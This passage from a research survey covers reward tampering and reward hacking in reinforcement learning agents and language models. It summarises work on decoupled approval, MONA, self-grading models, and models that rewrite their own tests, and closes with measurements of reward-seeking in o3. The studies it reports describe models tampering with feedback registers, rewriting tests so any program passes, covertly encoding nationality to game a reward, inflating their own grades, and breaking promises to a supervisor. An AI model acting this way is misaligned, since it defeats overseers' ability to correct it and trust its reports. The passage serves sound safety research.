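The guarantee applies to the average update and does not ensure that training will succeed. A neural network can get stuck at a mediocre policy with decoupled feedback, just as it can with perfect feedback. For a very simple policy that mixes two fixed policies, Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update never lowers the expected approval.

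### A correction for Q-learning

They also adapted Q-learning, but having the agent draw each query independently was not enough. In a test case with the same numbers as the button example, the Q-table without a further correction gave the tampering action a higher value on almost every step.

This happens because the policy changes during training. Suppose the robot presses the button on 90 percent of steps in some periods and 10 percent in others, with equal time in each. When it presses often, the button adds 9 to the average answer, and nine in ten queries are about pressing. When it presses rarely, the button adds 1, and one in ten queries is about pressing. Over the whole run, answers about pressing average 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, and answers about wiping average 1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8. The two draws are independent at every step, but both follow the policy, so pressing becomes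 more or less frequent in both at the same time, which statisticians call confounding.

The remedy is to divide the step size by the probability of the query, so that rarer queries get larger steps. The two periods then have equal weight in each action's average, and the averages return to 6 for wiping and 5 for pressing. The policy-gradient method needs no such correction, because ∇ log π = ∇π / π already includes the division.

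Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the difference between any two actions' entries converges to the true difference in approval. They ran each version 100 times on the small test case from random starting values. The corrected version preferred the right action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 runs, the uncorrected version in 15, and Q-learning with standard approval in none.

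### Apples, a locked door and movable blocks

Most simulators keep the reward in a part of the program that the agent cannot reach, so they can't be used to study tampering. Kumar and colleagues removed this protection in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which feedback passes through objects called registers. In the version that Uesato and colleagues used, a register consists of a base block and an offset block, and the distance between them represents a number. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks like any other object. Moving the offset block falsifies the feedback at the next step, and moving the base block does so at every later step.

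In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent sees the world in first person and collects apples within a time limit. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple, worth 10, lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and taking it ends the episode. The best plan is therefore to gather the small apples first. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. These were the results in 2020:

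| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, standard approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, standard approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row learned from the true reward without any registers. It had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent presumably reflects accidental collisions. The decoupled policy-gradient agent moved the blocks no more often than this agent. The decoupled Q-learning agent moved them twice as often, possibly because the correction works less well when a neural network replaces a table of Q-values. Adding a penalty for detected tampering to standard reinforcement learning did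 not solve the problem.

Uesato and colleagues also tried imitation learning, in which the register holds the number of the action that a demonstrator would take. The agents did well when the feedback was secure but much worse when it came through the registers. Bumping a block once can shift every later value in the episode by a constant. Approval feedback still works after such a shift because the differences between actions stay the same, but in imitation learning the shift changes the demonstrated action's number to that of a different action.

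### How much of the improvement came from decoupling

Most of the improvement in the table appears before decoupling is added. Switching from standard reinforcement learning to the policy gradient with standard approval cut tampering from 78 to 18 percent and raised the return from 1.0 to 13.4. Decoupling then cut tampering to 6 percent but raised the return by only 0.3, less than the variation that Uesato and colleagues allow for between runs. Decoupling mattered more for Q-learning, where it raised the return by 2.4.

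In the first of these steps, the agent stops looking ahead and starts to receive approval that already includes the supervisor's judgement about the future. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, but the agents' behaviour suggests how short-sightedness helps. An agent with standard approval gathered apples as intended until it happened to come across a register. It then threw the register to get a high reading and went back to the apples. It didn't seek out distant registers, because walking to one brought no immediate gain.

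Short-sightedness may therefore be enough when every opportunity to tamper is far from the route to the goal. Uesato and colleagues expect it to be less reliable when a single action is large. For example, one action might be the instruction "tidy the office", which a lower-level controller carries out over several minutes. Tampering can happen within that one action, so an agent that looks only one step ahead can still benefit from it.

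A second experiment tested decoupling more directly. Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 random CFMDPs with ten states and four actions each, in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. An agent succeeded if it achieved at least 80 percent of the approver's return. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in all 1,000 and the standard one in 35 percent. The two agents were equally short-sighted, so the difference is due to decoupling. The corruption in these environments depended only on the state, as the proof requires, so the results confirm that the theorem works in practice but are little evidence about other kinds of corruption.

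REALab is a harder test because its corruption probably breaks the assumption, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. The test is also small, as they averaged over two training runs per agent, and standard reinforcement learning varied by 20 percentage points across three runs. Decoupling made no clear difference on Seek-Avoid, another REALab task. The approver in Seek-Avoid had learned to disapprove of tampering, and four of the five approval agents tampered in 1 percent of episodes and the fifth in 3 percent.

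No person supplied the approval in any of these experiments. In Unlock Door it came from the network of the agent with secure reward, which scored each action by how much better it was than the average action. This approval was unlimited and about as good as it could be. Training took roughly 100 million steps with a query at each, far more queries than people could answer. Uesato and colleagues point to earlier approval-based agents that learned a bowling video game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those agents did not use decoupling.

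### Actions that raise only their own rating

The weakest part of the theory is the assumption that corruption affects all queries in the same way, which Uesato and colleagues say is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback only for queries about those same actions.

Suppose the robot's button now adds 10 only to answers about pressing the button. If the robot presses it on a fraction q of steps, answers about wiping average 1 and answers about pressing average 10q, so pressing looks better when q is above 0.1. A robot that starts by pressing on 50 percent of steps will learn to press all the time, while one that starts at 5 percent will learn to stop. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their agents did well in REALab because self-aggrandising actions like this one were rare at the start, and they hope to prove that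 the method still works when such actions start out rare enough. An untrained agent may well meet that condition, since it has to find a way to tamper by chance, but an agent that already understands how people rate it may not.

Permanent effects are worse. If a single press raised all later answers about pressing by 10, the robot would observe 10 for pressing and 1 for wiping whatever it did afterwards, and changing which action it asked about would not help. The majority vote has the same weakness when a supervisor is wrong about one room.

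Language models make this limit more serious. Their actions are mostly text, and a supervisor has to read a text to rate it. A persuasive text will influence its own rating even if the model never sends it. The corruption then comes from the query itself, so an independent draw cannot remove it.

### Judging actions that nobody takes

Decoupled approval requires a supervisor with good judgment instead of an incorruptible sensor. The theory assumes that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to give the highest approval to the action that is best in the long run. Decoupling makes this harder because the supervisor often has to rate an action the agent never takes, which means imagining its consequences. Some actions are also hard to rate. Most people could say whether a robot should go to the kitchen, but few could say whether it should apply slightly more current to its left elbow.

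Approval is also hard to give because the right rating for an action depends on what the agent will do next. Carrying a tray of glasses across a room may be the best action for a robot that walks well, but it is a bad one if the robot stumbles. The simulated approver in REALab rated each action as if the best possible behaviour would follow. Ideally, approval would reflect the agent's current abilities and change as it learned, but a human supervisor would find this difficult.

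The proofs also don't cover generalisation. The convergence result is for a table, in which learning about one state doesn't affect any other. A neural network applies what it learns in one state to others, and an agent that had no opportunity to tamper in training might still tamper in a new situation. Uesato and colleagues leave this question open.

The agent requests feedback on actions drawn from its own policy, so it can learn that an action is good only if its policy sometimes selects that action. In the small test case, the decoupled policy gradient learned to prefer the right action in 95 of 100 runs. In the other five, the starting values were so unfavourable that the agent hardly ever explored that action. Language models can have the same problem because they begin training with strong habits. According to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models with 1.5 to 14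 billion parameters settled on strategies that earned observed reward in simple text-based worlds before they had encountered the safe policy. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not fix this. The experiments did not use decoupled feedback, but a model whose policy never selects the safe action would not request feedback on it either.

### Later relatives of the method

When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced their work on decoupled approval, they described the method as closely related to two older proposals. One is Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent, which takes the actions its supervisor would rate most highly. The other is Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that learns only from answers no human supervisor has seen, so it cannot gain by influencing the reader. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025)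 similarly proposes asking an AI system how likely an event is on the assumption that its answer has no effect on the world, for instance because someone deletes the answer immediately.

"Decouple" also has a weaker meaning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, like many who train agents on human comparisons, use one set of recorded behaviour to learn the reward and a separate set to train the policy. This separates the two learning processes but does not make the question independent of the action in the way the proof requires.

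The closest successor for language models is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the short horizon and the approval but drops the separate query, so the agent receives feedback on the action it takes. MONA is designed to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a check with one action and exploiting the gap with another.

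One experiment with MONA used a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash to review invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's decisions were more accurate than cash flow alone would allow, because it had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model received the same rewards at each step, but the reward for the decision no longer influenced how it rewrote the application. Its decisions were about 70 percent accurate and did not use nationality.

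Farquhar and colleagues then tried a form of approval that they call conceptually related to the 2020 method. A frozen copy of a model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the summary was approved according to how well that decision turned out. Because the frozen model was not learning, the model in training could not coordinate with its future self. Reward hacking still returned, as the model wrote summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the profitable decision.

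This result is a warning about approval that depends on outcomes, and it tests decoupled approval only indirectly. In the 2020 method, a supervisor judges a proposed action without seeing it carried out, whereas here the score came from what happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer. If the overseer instead waits for the result and bases approval on it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

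An agent trained with MONA still has a reason to manipulate the approval for its current step, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. Decoupling removes the part of that incentive that comes from tampering with the channel while acting. The two methods could therefore complement each other, although neither would stop the agent from taking an action that looks better than it is. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add in a blog post about MONA that the path to a disastrous result might look best to people at every step.

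A reader of the post objected that an agent trained this way would learn to please its judges and be useless at real tasks. Shah replied that a weak agent's mistakes would tend to get corrected. If the task is to book a table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the restaurant's menu, the overseer can approve going back at the next step. I find this convincing when the overseer is merely careless, but less so when the agent has learned what its overseer likes to read.

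How good the approval has to be is still unclear. Farquhar and colleagues varied its quality in a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and get rewarded for two. With noisier approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, and looking too far ahead led it to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did the task properly at some horizon.

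Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in this grid with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the estimates. In the data released with the original experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning ended up hacking in 91.5 percent of episodes, and MONA with perfect approval behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath's best agent with learned approval never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes and mostly failed at the task. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low score may be due more to the short training than to the quality of the approval.

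## Language models that set or reach their own reward

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the grader that scores its answers may be a person, a program that runs tests, another language model or the model itself. The model gets a score only for the answers it writes, just as the robot gets a reading only in the room it has entered. The parts of a corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) therefore have counterparts in this kind of training:

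| In the CRMDP | In language model training |
|---|---|
| State | A prompt and the answer the model has written to it |
| Action | Writing the answer |
| True reward | How good the developers would judge the answer to be if they could check it fully |
| Observed reward | The grader's score |
| Corrupt state | An answer that the grader scores wrongly |
| Self-observed reward | The model gets scores only for its own answers |

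Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the two rewards the proxy gap. They distinguish several ways a model can exploit it, including writing what the grader overrates, such as long or flattering answers, and altering the tests, logs or tools that the grader relies on.

If the model has rewritten the tests, an untouched copy would still give the right score. But if a grader overrates long answers, a second copy of it would not help, because it would overrate them too.

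In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a result closely related to the No Free Lunch theorem for a grader that the model has not altered. Their grader accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The training record, which contains the prompts, the answers, the verdicts and anything computed from them, would be the same whichever of the accepted answers were correct. One group of accepted answers could be correct and another wrong, or the reverse. A change to training that makes wrong answers rarer in one case makes correct answers rarer in the other. No method that uses only the record can therefore guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

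They also tested a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. When training also used audits that revealed whether accepted answers were correct, 97.2 percent of the test answers were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2 percent. An audit serves as a safe observer because it checks an answer without using the faulty grader.

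The analogy is weakest on prior knowledge, because the robot starts out knowing nothing about the rooms, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal from text. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the correct answers to some training problems with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the training answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new problems. The Qwen models presumably drew on abilities they already had, since the false rewards contained little information about the right answers.

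### A model that grades itself

The simplest way to give a model control over its reward is to let it choose the number. Africa and Ting first prove when an agent should prefer such control to doing its task. Suppose one action always produces the maximum observed reward of 1 and is available in every state. Every task action has an expected observed reward of at most r, where r is less than 1. An agent that always takes the manipulating action collects

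1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that takes a task action once and then does as well as possible collects at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

The first total exceeds the second by at least 1 − r, so the manipulating action is better for every discount factor. With r = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and 9.6, which are the values that Q-learning found for the shower and the kitchen.

In the language-model version, the model writes an answer and then gives itself a grade between 0 and 1, which becomes its reward. A grade of 1 earns the maximum whatever the answer says. Africa and Ting compared this arrangement with two others:

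- In the control condition, the model did not grade itself, and an external score set its reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model graded itself, but the external score still set its reward.
- In the self-grade condition, the model's own grade was its reward.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. For summaries, "accuracy" meant ROUGE, a measure of how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

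The effect was largest on summarisation. When Llama's own grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The self-graded model's grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 on average, compared with about 0.55 in the honest condition. On film reviews, where right answers are easier to identify, the gap under self-grading was only about 0.20.

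So the model overrated its summaries even when its grades did not affect its reward. The comparison suggests that control over the reward added about 0.37 to the excess, though part of this may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades. In the honest condition, the reward depended only on the answer, which the model wrote before the grade. Training therefore did not, on average, directly push the grades up or down, for the same reason that corruption cancels in decoupled approval.

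Mistral was an exception on arithmetic because it kept an accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. A simpler explanation is that the model could already do single-digit sums, and answering correctly did not affect its reward in this condition.

Africa and Ting describe the honest condition as decoupling the grade from the reward. This is related to decoupled feedback but differs from it, because the model still gets an external score only for the summary it has just written. In the flat, this would be like replacing the faulty shower sensor with a working one without letting the robot observe the shower from the kitchen. If the external score overrated some kind of summary, the model would have no other observation to correct the score.

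A model can also raise its own score without setting it directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from the model's answers to questions about its own solutions. Late in training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would then approve. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1 percent of the prompts prevented the collapse. Egashira and colleagues needed far more correction, so the amount required depends on the fault and the task.

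*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar problem with a separate judge. The model, which simulates environments for other agents, learned to insert praise for itself into its output. One remedy was to base part of the reward on a rule-based check, which the judge's biases could not affect.

Inflated scores alone do not show that a model is trying to get reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a system in which one model repeatedly revises its work and another judges it. The judge's scores can keep rising while the quality of the work falls, even though neither model's parameters change. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence whether people trust it, deploy it or use its output as training data. Ignoring the grade when calculating the reward would not remove these motives.

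### Models that can change their own tests

In coding tasks, a model may be able to alter the tests that grade its work. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models this access while training them on medium and hard programming problems, but did not tell them to change the tests. The models earned a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing every test.

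Both models went through the same three phases. For about the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests, but their own programs usually failed the new ones. They then turned to solving the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

After training, Wu and Tang measured how often the models tampered when they could and how many problems they solved when they couldn't. Each cell gives the tampering rate, followed by the share of problems solved:

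| Training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 2.5% / 15.2% | 1.9% / 6.8% |
| Access, no remedy | 99.9% / 1.2% | 78.9% / 1.9% |
| Access, penalty from a judge | 31.6% / 8.1% | 23.6% / 4.3% |
| Access, penalty based on internal activity | 24.9% / 12.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% |

The judge was another language model, which looked for attempts to exploit the grader. For the last method, Wu and Tang compared the model's internal activity on pairs of sentences that differed in whether they described an illegitimate shortcut. They then reduced the reward for attempts during which the model's activity resembled its activity on the shortcut sentences. Both methods add information that the test results do not contain but leave a substantial amount of tampering.

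Easier problems also made tampering less likely. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, although Llama did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to tampering sooner. The models were therefore more likely to tamper when honest solutions earned little reward.

A model can learn to exploit a corrupt reward only if it sometimes produces the output that earns it, whereas the agents in the CRMDP proofs typically visit every state. Africa and Ting's lemma describes the best policy for observed reward but does not show that training will find it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test for its solution in another, and let them edit both. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. EleutherAI's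 *Investigating reward hacking* reports that its researchers could not produce high rates of reward hacking in any training run they could feasibly study, and that many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty solutions that passed inadequate tests.

But a model can learn the exploit from earlier training. Khalifa and colleagues also trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They kept only examples that passed the tests, but o4-mini had cheated in 1.2 percent of them without being asked. After reinforcement learning, two models that had not cheated before did so in more than 96 percent of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did.

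The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Of one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, another language model classified 41 percent as cheating, up from 4 percent.

Removing the cheating examples beforehand kept the cheating rate near zero and gave the best performance on the actual puzzles. This required checking the true answers, but only once. Penalizing tampering during reinforcement learning also worked fairly well, and a program could detect the tampering by comparing files. Strict instructions not to change the tests reduced cheating too, but the model then stopped solving the puzzles.

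Larger models may need less help to find an exploit. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks with exploitable graders. Both models reliably learned to cheat, and then also cheated on tasks with a different structure. A small model's failure to find an exploit is therefore weak evidence that a larger one will fail to find it.

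### Securing the grader

The obvious fix in these experiments is to stop the model from changing the tests. Wu and Tang agree that restricting access is generally simpler than their own method, and say they gave the models access to make tampering easy to study. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the tests in files the model cannot write to.

Preventing reward exploits is harder when a model trains in many environments at once. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trained a system on collective rewards, audited its environments before training but still needed 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. One environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and others contained the solution where the model could find it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a separate agent to search for exploits, fixed them, and repeated the search until the agent found none. This is a sensible precaution,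 but it can't rule out exploits that only a more capable model would find.

Each repair removes some corrupt states if somebody knows about them. But a secure grader can still be wrong. The grader in Moya and colleagues' experiment worked as programmed, but it checked only two digits, so the model did not need to tamper with it.

### Whether the model follows the grader or the people

The RL agent and the CR agent of the 2017 analysis would behave alike if they knew that every sensor worked. Similarly, a language model that does what its grader rewards is hard to tell apart from one that does what people want, as long as the grader rewards what people want.

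*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026), tests whether a model is reward-seeking, meaning that it tends to base its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers train two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents say that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. For the other, the preferences are reversed. If each copy uses the quotation marks it believes its grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

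The documents have to mention both the grader and the users, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might conclude that users wanted the same thing. Stating the preference in the prompt instead would not work well, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

The researchers applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They used three aspects of coding style and 14 coding tests. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, adds that the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

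A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
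|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model often broke its promise when it had learned that the grader would reward doing so, even though the same documents described its developers as wanting honesty. This is like a robot trained with RL that goes to the shower even when it has learned that the sensor there is broken.

Training a model to cheat on coding tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models trained this way. Averaged over the three opponents, the gap in favour of the grader on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The exploits the models had learned did not appear in the invented documents, so the change was not limited to them.

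The method is better at measuring changes than absolute levels. To check it, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader before this training. A bias in the documents could affect every result, but it would not easily explain why the gap grew between two stages of the same run. The evidence about o3 comes from one run and mostly from short programming tasks.

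Cheating and reward-seeking can also occur separately. A model may cheat out of a learned habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without any belief about a grader. Africa and Ting's self-graded models may have learned only to write high numbers. Conversely, a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. This makes reward-seeking hard to remove by further training, because a model that predicts its grader correctly earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intend.
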